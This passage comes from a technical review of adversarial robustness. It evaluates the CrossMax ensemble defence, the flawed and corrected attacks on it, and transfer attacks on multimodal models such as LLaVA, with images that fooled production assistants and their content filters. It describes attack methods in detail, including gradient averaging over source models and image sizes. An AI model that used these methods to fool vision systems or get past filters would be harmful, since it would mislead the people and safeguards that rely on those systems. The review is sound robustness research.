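To test the rule by itself, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the ten ResNet18 networks whose plain mean and median had fallen to about 0% accuracy at 8/255. They attacked each combination with the same two attacks from AutoAttack. CrossMax kept some accuracy even at 10/255. On CIFAR-10, they report a 17-fold advantage over standard averaging, though they give the budget as 6/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. The factor is so large partly because the plain mean had little accuracy left.

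They also removed or reordered the two subtractions before taking the median, and measured robust accuracy at 4/255:

| Subtractions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Step 1 only | 4% |
| Step 2 only | 0% |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0% |
| Step 1, then step 2 | 22% |

Only the full rule, with its steps in the right order, raised the measured accuracy. The networks were the same in every row, so the extra 18 points come entirely from how the ensemble combines their outputs. The experiment cannot show whether CrossMax removed adversarial examples or only made them harder for these two attacks to find.

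### The reported results

The main experiments combine the parts of the defence in stages. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet152 models, with robust accuracy measured at 8/255. The three checkpoints are the network's weights after each of the last three passes through the data.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
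| Multi-resolution network | 89.17 | 41.44 | 65.70 | 25.00 |
| CrossMax over three checkpoints | 91.06 | 67.97 | 66.63 | 47.66 |
| CrossMax over layers | 87.14 | 53.12 | 65.71 | 46.29 |
| CrossMax over three such layer ensembles | 90.20 | 71.88 | 67.71 | 48.16 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 87.00 | 78.13 | 61.17 | 51.28 |
| Best RobustBench score at the time | | 73.71 | | 42.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input gives about 40% robust accuracy, combining layers adds roughly 10 points, and combining three separately trained layer ensembles adds almost 20 more. On CIFAR-100, the multi-resolution input and combining layers contribute about equally and account for nearly all of the robustness.

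The adversarial training used one-step FGSM examples for only a few passes through the data. Fort and Lakshminarayanan see the extra gain as a sign that their method complements adversarial training. But such a weak training attack is a reason for caution, as it was with thermometer encoding.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" also reports results for a smaller ResNet18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, to check that the robustness did not simply come from pretraining on ImageNet. The training images were blended in pairs, which helped only when the network had multi-resolution inputs. With CrossMax over its layers, this network had 76.94% clean and 64.06% robust accuracy.

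All the CIFAR-10 results in the table come from 128 test images. The 71.88% score has a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points either way, so the model's true accuracy could be clearly worse or better than the best score of the time. The 4.4-point lead with adversarial training is also within the margin of error. The two highest CIFAR-100 scores come from 512 images each. Chance is unlikely to explain the 8.6-point lead with adversarial training, but it is more likely to explain the 5.5-point lead without it.

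The paper also contains a second, lower set of scores, because AutoAttack's version for randomised models runs two forms of APGD one after the other and the paper lists an accuracy for each. After the second attack, the best model without adversarial training had an accuracy of 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. With adversarial training, the figures were 72.65% and 43.04%. On these lower scores, none of the models clearly beats the best result of the time.

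The model's randomness probably explains the difference. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe robust accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go through the network again. The noise is new on this second pass, so the network may correctly classify an image that had fooled it once. This is a reasonable way to measure a random model's average accuracy only if the attack has tried to make each image fool the model reliably. AutoAttack usually stops at its first success, which is one reason it badly overestimated the robustness of Sitawarin and colleagues' random defence.

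Fort and Lakshminarayanan chose the version for randomised models because it was the strongest standard attack against their model. They ran it only at the end and did not tune the model against it. This keeps a defender from adjusting the model to that attack, but it does not make the attack stronger.

Jabary partly tested how much the architecture contributes. The released code included improvements the paper had not mentioned, such as randomly shuffling the order of the resolutions. Jabary trained models with and without three additions: the noise and other random changes, this shuffling, and light adversarial training. Without any of them, PGD attacks on the final or intermediate layers could push CIFAR-10 accuracy close to zero. With all three, accuracy fell far less. Jabary concludes that the design does not provide robustness without adversarial training. The comparison does not fully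 support this conclusion, because the weaker model also lacked the noise, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan consider essential.

### Recognisable attacks

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's most striking argument for real robustness is a set of generated images. They started from a plain grey image and took 400 gradient steps to make the multi-resolution network assign it to a chosen class. This produced recognisable images, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces patterns that look like noise. They include four examples for each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to show that they did not pick only the best ones. The best adversarially trained model of the time gave suggestive patterns but not convincing pictures.

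Attacks on photographs also made changes that people could interpret. One turned a pear into two apples by adding an edge down the middle. Another used the white of a cloud as snow on a mountain, and a third made an elephant green and spiky to resemble a dinosaur. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 128 levels.

The pictures seem to be evidence against gradient masking. If the gradients were useless, following them for hundreds of steps should not produce a picture of an apple. Adversarially trained models are also known to have gradients that people can interpret. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise more generally that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to a person.

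The hypothesis assumes that adversarial examples exist because people and networks classify images in slightly different ways. Training gives a network a label for each picture but does not fully convey how people see. If an attacker could change the network's answer only by changing what a person would see, there would be no mismatch left to exploit. A companion essay, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), presents this mismatch as a small version of the wider problem of getting AI systems to share human judgements.

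But the pictures cannot show that small attacks fail. A budget of 128 levels is 16 times the one used to measure robustness, and the attacks that started from grey had no such limit. The gradient may be useful over long distances and still not lead to an adversarial example a few levels away. Most of the pictures also come from the multi-resolution network, apparently without CrossMax, so they provide little evidence about the gradients of the full defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show only six examples of attacks on their most robust ensemble.

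Their own experiments also suggest another reason why the attacks are recognisable. They attacked a set of ordinary pretrained classifiers, building the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions:

P = Σ rescale(Pᵣ), summed over the resolutions r.

They also added random shifts and noise during the attack. The resulting attacks on ordinary classifiers looked like the target classes, even though these classifiers are not robust. Coarse patterns, shifts and noise can therefore be enough to make an attack recognisable. The defence applies similar operations to every image before classifying it, so attacks on it could look meaningful whether or not it is robust.

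The hypothesis also has a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on ME-Net also produce interpretable changes, even though Tramèr and colleagues had shown that ME-Net has little robustness of its own.

### Does CrossMax hide gradients?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested whether the last step of CrossMax was masking gradients. They combined the layers of a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, using either the second-highest score or a plain mean after different subtractions. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

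| Subtractions | Second-highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88 | 40.62 |
| Step 1 only | 46.88 | 48.44 |
| Step 2 only | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Step 1, then step 2 | 57.81 | 39.06 |

They reason that if picking the second-highest score only hid the gradients, replacing it with a mean should destroy most of the measured robustness. Accuracy fell substantially, from 57.81% to 39.06%, but most of it remained.

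The test kept the noise and random shifts, which may have hindered the attack on both versions, so the 39.06% could be too high. The figures are also imprecise. With a mean, step 1 lowers the scores of all classes by the same amount, so it cannot change the prediction or help an attack. The gap of almost 8 points between 40.62% and 48.44% must therefore come from chance or rounding errors.

The formula for CrossMax gives a more specific reason for doubt. As long as most members rank the right class first, the median gives that class a score of exactly 0. A small change to the image does not alter this score, so it has no gradient. The attack has to work through the wrong classes, whose scores are differences between two members. If the median member gives class B a score of m after step 1, and B's strongest supporter gives it M, then B's final score is m − M and its gradient is

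∇m − ∇M.

Following the gradient of the first term raises the median member's score for B. Following the gradient of the second lowers the score of the member that rates B highest, which works against the attack. If the two members are similar, most of the gradient cancels. PGD can still use a very small gradient because it needs only the sign, but the remaining gradient reflects how the members differ, while a change that would fool them all depends on what they have in common.

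The result for three checkpoints fits this explanation. Weights saved after consecutive epochs of one training run should be very similar, and averaging members with nearly identical gradients gives almost no protection. Yet CrossMax over three checkpoints raised measured accuracy from 41.44% to 67.97% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.00% to 47.66% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call it somewhat surprising that such close checkpoints work so well. A simple test could separate real robustness from cancelled gradients by making adversarial images against the same members with a mean in place of CrossMax, then classifying those images with the full defence.

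## Attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" and the dispute over them

Attackers have since run that test on the released version of the defence, and most of its measured robustness disappeared. Researchers still dispute how much is left, partly because the first published attack contained a software error.

### The first report and its error

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues), posted on 22 November 2024, reported that an adaptive attack at 8/255 cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences, were among its co-authors.

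Fort tried to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of every change, and got inconsistent results. The group's code turned out to produce changes that far exceeded the budget. Zhang confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later, and Fort described it in a note dated 22 January 2025.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each meant to refine the result of the one before. Within a round, the code kept every pixel value within 8 levels of the starting image. But from the second round on, the starting image was the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A pixel could therefore move up to 8 levels further from its original value in each round, or 160 levels over twenty rounds. When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8 levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and about 30.5 after four.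 One of the altered images in the note had changed by 83 levels, which takes at least eleven rounds.

Continuing from the last result is a sensible way to run a long attack, as long as the code still measures the change from the original image. Without that check, 16 rounds can turn any image uniform grey, so low accuracy after many rounds is not evidence about robustness at 8/255. Carlini had used the same arithmetic to show that another defence's claimed accuracy was impossible.

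A one-line check comparing each finished image with its original would have caught the error. Anyone can run this check if the attackers share their images. Tramèr and colleagues had offered to share theirs in their 2020 study, and the creators of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results.

The corrected version of the report, retitled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, adds Schlarmann, Croce and Hein as authors and includes their evaluation of the defence. With all changes kept within the budget, accuracy is 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures are 7 and 13 points higher than those first reported, but most of the drop from 62% and 48% remains.

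### Why standard attacks missed so much

Zhang and colleagues trace the defence's high scores to gradient masking, caused by its randomness and its way of combining predictions. They found that its loss surface is spiky, with the loss rising and falling abruptly as the image changes slightly. The gradient at one point is therefore a poor guide to the loss even a small step away.

Noise is one cause of the spikes, because the same image gives a different loss each time it goes through the network. CrossMax can add to the spikes. It takes each class's score from one member at a time, so the slope changes suddenly whenever the score switches to another member.

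The earlier CrossMax example shows how little of the ensemble the gradient covers. The three members' logits for classes A, B and C were (5, 3, 0), (4, 3, 1) and (0, 20, 0), and an attacker had already fooled the third member. CrossMax gave A a score of 0 and B a score of −1.

- A's score is fixed at 0 and has no gradient, because two of the three members still rank A first.
- B's score depends only on the second member. It equals that member's logit for B minus its logit for A, or 3 − 4 = −1. The third member supplies the maximum that CrossMax subtracts in step 2, but B is that member's favourite class, so the maximum is fixed at 0.

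If the logits were averaged, all three members would contribute to the gradient. Leaving some of them out hardly matters in this case, because the attacker has to fool only one more member. The gradient is much less useful at the start of an attack, when every member still classifies the input correctly.

Suppose the three members favour A over B by 2, 1 and 1.5, and the attacker finds a change that raises B's logit by the same amount in all of them. Leaving class C aside, A's lead over B develops like this:

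| Rise in B's logit | A's lead, mean of logits | A's lead, CrossMax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both rules fail at the same point, so CrossMax makes this ensemble no more robust than a mean does. But CrossMax's output doesn't change for the first two thirds of the way to that point, so an attack that follows its gradient gets no signal of progress. The output stays flat because the second subtraction subtracts the highest score any member gives B from each member's score for B, and these differences stay the same if all the scores rise together.

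Fort and Lakshminarayanan had concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients. They tested this by replacing CrossMax's last step with a mean, but the version with both subtractions would still have had the flat stretch. CrossMax can't have been the only obstacle, because a mean without any subtractions also kept about 40% accuracy in that test. The noise or some real robustness from the light adversarial training could explain that.

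Zhang and colleagues also ran Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test, in which an attack has to find planted adversarial examples. The attack found 60% of them, well below the 95% needed to pass, so if it finds no adversarial examples for a model, that doesn't show that the model has none.

Jabary's thesis, dated 1 January 2025, contains another sign of gradient masking. Attacks on the whole ensemble were generally ineffective, but PGD on the final or intermediate layers could bring some models' accuracy close to zero. Attacking the whole ensemble should work at least as well as attacking part of it, unless the ensemble's gradients are less useful.

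### The corrected attack in stages

The corrected report strengthens the attack in stages. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 62 | 48 |
| PGD with many steps | 54 | 35 |
| Transfer from a copy that averages its members | 33 | 22 |
| The same, with EOT | 28 | 20 |
| Further tuning | 11 | 14 |

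A long run of ordinary PGD already beats AutoAttack by 8 and 13 points. This may be because AutoAttack halves its step size when the loss stops improving. On a spiky surface, the loss can seem to stall while the attack is still moving in a useful direction, so the steps may become too small too early.

For the third row, the attackers made a copy of the defence with a mean in place of CrossMax, created adversarial images against the copy, and classified them with the original defence. Averaged probabilities can stand in for a majority vote in the same way. This attack produced the largest drop on CIFAR-10, 21 points, and one of the two largest on CIFAR-100. The original defence still used CrossMax when it classified the images, so CrossMax had made these adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

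EOT, which averages gradients over the defence's random choices, lowered accuracy by another 5 and 2 points. It might have lowered accuracy more if the attackers had added it first, because the order of the stages affects how much each one seems to contribute. These drops therefore don't show that the noise was a minor obstacle.

The last round of tuning removed another 17 points on CIFAR-10. Such a large gain so late suggests the attack may still have had room to improve, so 11% could be too high.

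The table also suggests that, on both data sets, AutoAttack found only about a third as many adversarial examples as the final attack. If the released models were about as accurate on clean images as the layer ensembles in the defence paper (87% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100), AutoAttack fooled them on about 25% of CIFAR-10 images and 18% of CIFAR-100 images, and the final attack fooled them on about 76% and 52%.

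Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2020 that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This can happen unintentionally. During development, Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robustness with two of AutoAttack's standard attacks and chose a very small learning rate because it gave higher accuracy against those attacks. Choosing settings this way favours models on which the attacks fail, whether the models are robust or only have misleading gradients.

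### Fort's larger version

Fort objects that the group attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook. A stronger version, which combines predictions from all 54 layers of the ResNet152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The objection is reasonable, because breaking the demonstration version doesn't show how robust the best version is.

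But the figure is preliminary, and the note gives neither the number of test images nor the attack settings. Without a released model, other researchers can't try to lower the figure. Zhang and colleagues' attack also left the demonstration version with 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 until the final tuning lowered it to 14%. An accuracy slightly above 20% could therefore mean that the larger version is more robust, or that the attack on it was less well tuned.

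More layers do not automatically make the ensemble harder to fool. The released code gives each class its third-highest score across the layers, so a class gets 0, the highest possible score, if at least three layers rank it first. An attacker who makes three layers rank a wrong class first can therefore force a tie, even if the other 51 still rank the right class first. The note does not specify which rank the larger version uses.

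Even if the 20% figure is correct, it is less than half of the 48% originally reported and about half of the 42.67% that the best model on RobustBench had at the time.

### Attacks that people also misread

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures. The note shows two photographs altered within the budget, a house that the larger model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. When the audience at a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, saw these images with a short list of possible classes, most people chose the same wrong answers as the model.

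The principle is sound, because the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the correct label stays the same after the change. If an altered photograph of a house really looks like a road, a model that labels it "road" gives the same answer a person would. A fixed limit on the size of the change can't rule this out, especially in images only 32 pixels across. Jabary cites studies in which small adversarial changes misled people who had little time to look, and in which people recognised altered images with 85.4% accuracy. However, people can notice that an image has been altered without seeing a different object in it.

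Two images are very little evidence. The note presents them as demonstrations, not as a random sample of the successful attacks, and it does not report how many people took part or how they classified the unaltered photographs. A short list of classes also makes the model's answer easier to choose. Both mistakes are also between similar classes. CIFAR-100 groups house with road under "large man-made outdoor things" and sea with mountain under "large natural outdoor scenes". At 32 pixels, such scenes can be hard to tell apart even without an attack.

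If the released CIFAR-100 model's clean accuracy was about 66%, the strongest attack fooled it on about 52% of images. Raising its accuracy under attack from 14% back to the originally claimed 48% would require people to see the attacker's class in about two thirds of the successful attacks (34 of the 52 percentage points). Fort describes such cases as frequent but gives no figure.

The same correction would have to apply to the defence's competitors. Attacks on adversarially trained models often look meaningful to people too, so excusing such attacks could raise those models' scores. A fair comparison would require randomly sampling successful attacks on both kinds of model, then asking some people to classify the original images and others the altered ones, with all 100 classes to choose from.

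### Do recognisable gradients indicate robustness?

The wider hypothesis behind the defence is that a model is robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people, a property researchers call perceptually aligned gradients. Much of the evidence for a link concerns the converse, that robust models have such gradients. Adversarially trained networks have them. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found them in models that use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Neither result shows that every model with perceptually aligned gradients is robust.

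Zhang and colleagues argue that people can't judge the strength of a defence by whether the changes made by attacks look meaningful. Their counterexample is ME-Net, the defence that deletes random pixels, because attacks on it can also produce meaningful-looking changes. *ME-Net* (2019) reported that an adversarially trained version kept 62.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack on the reconstructed image, and 74.7% under one that confined the changes to the image's main structures. Both attacks ran for 1,000 steps. A stronger attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced this version's accuracy to 32%.

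Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the direction that the hypothesis needs. They trained networks to have recognisable gradients without showing them any adversarial examples, by minimising

L(f(x), y) + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), g(x, t))].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. In the second, ∇fₜ(x) is the gradient of the network's output for class t, and g(x, t) is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The penalty is 0 when the gradient and g(x, t) point the same way, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A simple choice for g is the difference between the average image of class t and the current image. A better one comes from a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images.

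The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients aligned with class averages | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Gradients aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial training for L∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Recognisable gradients seem to bring some robustness, and increasing λ improved both the pictures and the robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence against the link, but its results support a weaker version of the link. The benefit under an L∞ limit is moderate. On CIFAR-100, the best version kept 8.24% accuracy, compared with 14.63% for adversarial training, and at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 it kept only 1.92%. All these figures depend on AutoAttack, which can overestimate robustness.

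The pictures also don't show how large a change a model can withstand. Ganz and colleagues cite earlier work that found recognisable gradients even in models adversarially trained against only small changes. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that such gradients appear when a model reacts less to changes that make an image look unnatural than to changes that lead towards other natural images. Training with heavy noise can encourage this, and the 2024 defence adds a lot of noise to every image. The recognisable attacks on it are therefore consistent with robust accuracy in the range Ganz and colleagues measured, and give no reason to expect 72%.

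### The remaining 11% and 14%

An undefended network has essentially no robust accuracy at 8/255, so the defence may have added a little robustness. The noise and the smaller copies of the image could plausibly explain this, since both make fine-grained changes less useful to an attacker. But nobody has shown how much each part contributes under the strongest attack, or whether CrossMax adds anything.

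Under the corrected attack, robust accuracy was 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10. Both figures are upper bounds, and the one for CIFAR-100 looks particularly doubtful. Robust accuracy is normally lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because there are more wrong classes to predict, and both Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results and Ganz and colleagues' follow this pattern. The two released models may differ in some way that explains the reversal, but the attack may also have been further from optimal on CIFAR-100.

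Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 2017 has 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, four times that of the released version of the 2024 defence. The defence takes less compute to train, but it is not robust enough to replace adversarial training.

Jabary's thesis seems to be the only other independent evaluation of the defence. It used only FGSM, PGD and geometric patterns laid over the images, without EOT or a copy of the defence that averages its members, so it can't give a tighter bound than the corrected report.

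## Ensembles in multimodal models and in the attacker's hands

A multimodal model takes images and text as input. Its image encoder, a network, turns a photograph into a list of numbers called features. A projection layer converts these into input for a language model, which then writes a caption or answers a question. Some developers use two encoders to capture finer detail. The pair is also an ensemble, but its members produce features instead of answers.

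### Two encoders feeding one language model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested pairs of encoders in LLaVA, an open multimodal model. They used four encoders:

- CLIP is the usual choice and has had no adversarial training.
- FARE is CLIP after adversarial training on ImageNet that keeps its features close to the original ones.
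- AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are larger encoders, with 632 million and 1 billion parameters. Their adversarial training used image–text pairs from the web, followed by ImageNet.

*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports the same scores for these pairs and describes how the model combines the encoders' features. Each encoder φ has its own projection layer W, and the language model receives both W₁φ₁(x) and W₂φ₂(x), which it learns to use from unaltered images.

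The attack was 100 steps of APGD, the self-adjusting attack from AutoAttack, with gradients taken through the whole model. The table shows results on 500 images from each of two data sets. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches the captions people wrote for the same image, and it can exceed 100. The question score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Encoders | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
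|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.49 | 12.35 | 8.36 | 75.66 | 34.80 | 33.82 |
| FARE | 117.94 | 61.07 | 46.66 | 66.72 | 42.50 | 39.66 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.43 | 93.84 | 72.69 | 66.36 | 50.96 | 36.64 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.40 | 93.21 | 75.58 | 68.02 | 52.12 | 41.26 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.94 | 18.07 | 10.88 | 76.26 | 32.56 | 30.20 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.79 | 64.76 | 49.29 | 67.90 | 42.82 | 39.98 |
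| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.89 | 94.44 | 77.09 | 68.58 | 52.10 | 40.14 |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raises the caption score on unaltered images by almost 16 points. But under attacks of size 4/255, it lowers the score from 93.21 to 18.07, not far above CLIP's own 12.35. Pairing AdvXL-G with FARE instead also gives a score close to the weaker encoder's. Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder sets an upper limit on the ensemble's robustness.

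This is a good approximation but not a strict limit. At 4/255, the caption score of AdvXL-G with CLIP is only 7% of the way from the weaker encoder's score to the stronger one's, and AdvXL-G with FARE is 11% of the way. Still, both mixed pairs beat their weaker member on captions, and the two AdvXL encoders together score slightly higher than either one alone. On questions, AdvXL-G with CLIP does worse than CLIP alone. Most of these differences are only a few points, and with 500 images some could be due to chance.

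The question scores under attack are less reliable than the caption scores. CLIP's accuracy on questions barely changes when the budget doubles, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign that an attack is failing. A stronger version of the attack, which tries several correct answers as labels and attacks the surviving images again, reduced CLIP's accuracy from 34.80% to 0.52%. Malik and colleagues ran this version on two of the pairs, and the pattern stayed the same. At 4/255, AdvXL-G with FARE fell to 30.86%, close to FARE's 28.94% and far below AdvXL-G's 49.28%. The two AdvXL encoders together kept 49.46%.

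The encoders in the weakest pair, CLIP and AdvXL-G, share almost no mistakes. Images made to fool the CLIP version of LLaVA at 4/255 lowered the AdvXL-G version's caption score only from 110.40 to 110.32. In the other direction, the CLIP version's score fell from 126.49 to 122.85. Yet an attack on the pair reduced its score to 18.07. Yang and colleagues' DVERGE ensembles had the same weakness.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) paired DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, with either CLIP or a similar encoder called SigLIP, and altered only the image given to DINO, by up to 4/255. Although the other encoder received the original image, the caption score fell from 113.75 to 10.71 with CLIP and from 125.94 to 35.34 with SigLIP. A real attacker could not do this, because both encoders would receive the same image, but the test shows that correct features from one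 encoder may not be enough to keep the answer correct.

A better single encoder seems more useful than a second one. Malik and colleagues also tested a CLIP-sized version of AdvXL without the final training on ImageNet. Alone, it scored 120.31 on captions without an attack and 53.14 under the stronger attack at 8/255, while the two larger AdvXL encoders together scored 108.89 and 48.24. The single encoder also takes much less computation. The comparison of scores is slightly uneven because the group fine-tuned the language model differently in the two experiments.

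### Why joining features differs from voting

In a vote, each member counts once, however far an attack has pushed it. When encoders' features are joined, one attacked encoder can outweigh the other. Suppose CLIP's features add 3 to the right answer's lead in the language model and AdvXL-G's add 2. If an attack changes these contributions to −7 and 1.5, the lead becomes −5.5 and the model answers wrongly, even though the features from AdvXL-G, the robust encoder, still favour the right answer. Averaging logits fails in the same way, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to prevent this.

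Training on unaltered images can make this worse, because it doesn't reward the language model for relying on the robust encoder, and CLIP's features are more useful when there is no attack. The scores without an attack fit this explanation, since AdvXL-G with CLIP performs almost exactly like CLIP alone.

The weakest-member claim does not apply to voting. Suppose three separate models vote. An attacker can always fool the first, so its accuracy under attack is 0%, while the other two each withstand every permitted change on 70% of images. The vote fails only if one change fools at least two of the three models. It therefore keeps at least 70% accuracy if the two robust models are vulnerable on the same images, and at least 40% if they are vulnerable on different images.

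A vote can also be less robust than its weakest member. If each of three models is robust on a different third of the images, two of the three are vulnerable on every image. If an attacker can always fool both with a single change to the image, the vote's robust accuracy falls to 0%, although each model alone has 33%.

A majority vote needs at least three members, and Malik and colleagues tested only pairs, but a pair can still be combined in a way that limits the weaker member. Suppose a defender averages two classifiers' probabilities and gives the robust classifier a weight of 0.6. The fragile one can then lower the correct class's lead in the average by at most 0.4, so it cannot change the answer while the robust classifier's own lead stays above 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. MixedNUTS, which Bunzel's survey covers, is a practical example of a robust ensemble that combines a robust classifier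 with an ordinary, fragile one.

Captions are harder to combine by voting because two correct captions rarely use the same words. A defender could instead combine the models' probabilities for each next word, but none of these studies tested that.

### Averaging for transfer

Attackers can use averaging too. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model has to make adversarial examples on other networks (source models) and hope that they transfer. An attack on a single source model tends to exploit that network's peculiarities, which the target may not share. Averaging gradients over several source models cancels many of these peculiarities and keeps what the networks have in common. Averaging over several sizes of the image has a similar effect with a single network, because it favours changes that do not depend on the exact position of each pixel.

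A linear example shows the size of the effect. Suppose every network's gradient consists of a part c that all networks share and a private part three times as long, and that the private parts are at right angles to c and to each other. An attacker averages the gradients of K source models and moves the image a distance ε in that direction, measured in the L2 norm. The right answer's lead in an unseen network then falls by

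ε‖c‖ / √(1 + 9/K).

The lead falls by 0.32 times ε‖c‖ with one source model, 0.55 times with four and 0.80 times with sixteen. As the number of source models, K, grows, the private parts shrink, so more of the attacker's budget goes into the shared part.

Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, measured the effect of averaging over image sizes. Their method averages a source model's gradients over seven versions of each image, the original and six smaller or narrower copies. They attacked seven defended ImageNet models without using any information about them, on 1,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Three of the models had been adversarially trained on examples from other networks, and the other four cleaned or transformed the image first.

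On its own and with one source model, the method fooled the seven targets an average of 33% to 55% of the time, depending on the source. The group then added it to existing transfer attacks and tried a second source model. The table shows average success rates in percent. BSR is an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

| Starting attack | One source | One source, several sizes | Two sources | Two sources, several sizes |
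|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier methods combined | 53.5 | 64.1 | 72.0 | 84.3 |
| BSR | 40.4 | 74.1 | 58.9 | 86.4 |

Averaging over source models and averaging over image sizes both help the attacker, and they help most together. Against Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding, one of the seven targets, BSR succeeded 33% of the time with one source model and 85% of the time with two source models and several image sizes.

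These numbers probably overstate the threat to a well-defended model. The perturbation budget is twice the usual 8/255, the defences date from 2017 to 2020, and none is a modern adversarially trained network. The method also computes seven gradients per step where a basic attack computes one, and the tests did not give every attack the same computation. The benefit of adding smaller copies levelled off after two rounds of shrinking.

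Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised their multi-resolution perturbations against seven ImageNet classifiers at once. GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced named the intended class in all eight cases when shown the resulting pictures. This is weak evidence of adversarial transfer, because the pictures look like the intended class to people too.

Their attacks on photographs are more relevant. Using the same approach with open versions of CLIP, they altered a picture of a turtle to pass for a cannon and one of Stephen Hawking to pass for a Rick Astley music video. They report that the attacks transferred to GPT-4, Gemini Advanced, Claude 3, Bing AI and Google Lens. These are demonstrations on chosen images, without a success rate, so they show that transfer is possible but not how often it happens.

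### Keeping the members secret

Transfer attacks that use averaging weaken the argument that an ensemble vulnerable to white-box attacks is still safe if its members stay secret. The attacker only needs networks that resemble the members.

In the linear example, adding secret members gives no protection against transfer. If the target averages M networks of the same kind and its lead without an attack is unchanged, the formula for the transfer attack is the same for every M. The private parts of the members' gradients are at right angles to the attacker's change, so shrinking them by averaging does not change the attack's effect.

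Secrecy also helps the defender less as the ensemble grows, because averaging removes the members' peculiarities and makes the ensemble more like the attacker's own average. An attacker who knew all M members could lower the lead by ε‖c‖·√(1 + 9/M), which is 3.16 times ε‖c‖ for one network and 1.25 times for sixteen. Such an attack is about four times as strong as a transfer attack from sixteen source models when the target is a single network, but only 1.6 times as strong when the target is an ensemble of sixteen.

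The example assumes that the defender's networks share as much with the attacker's as they do with each other. When they share less with the attacker's, secrecy can help a great deal. Yang and colleagues' three-network DVERGE ensemble was more than twice as accurate against adversarial examples made on ordinary ensembles as against those made on other DVERGE ensembles. The protection therefore depended partly on attackers not knowing the training method, which is harder to keep secret than a random number and harder to replace if it leaks.

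The low transfer between CLIP and AdvXL-G suggests that choosing an encoder unlike the public ones might also help. But those adversarial images were each made against a single source model. An attacker who suspects that a system uses both kinds of encoder can include both among the source models.

Deployed models remain open to attacks of this kind. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) designed images to fool several public CLIP models at once. The images also misled six production models, with success rates of 22% to 100% in tests of mistaken identity and content filtering.

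Adversarial training gives some protection that does not depend on secrecy. Malik and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA on 100 adversarial images made against an ensemble of public encoders, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Versions using adversarially trained AdvXL encoders without the final ImageNet training named the main object correctly 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the next best robust model.

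## Averaging with a proof

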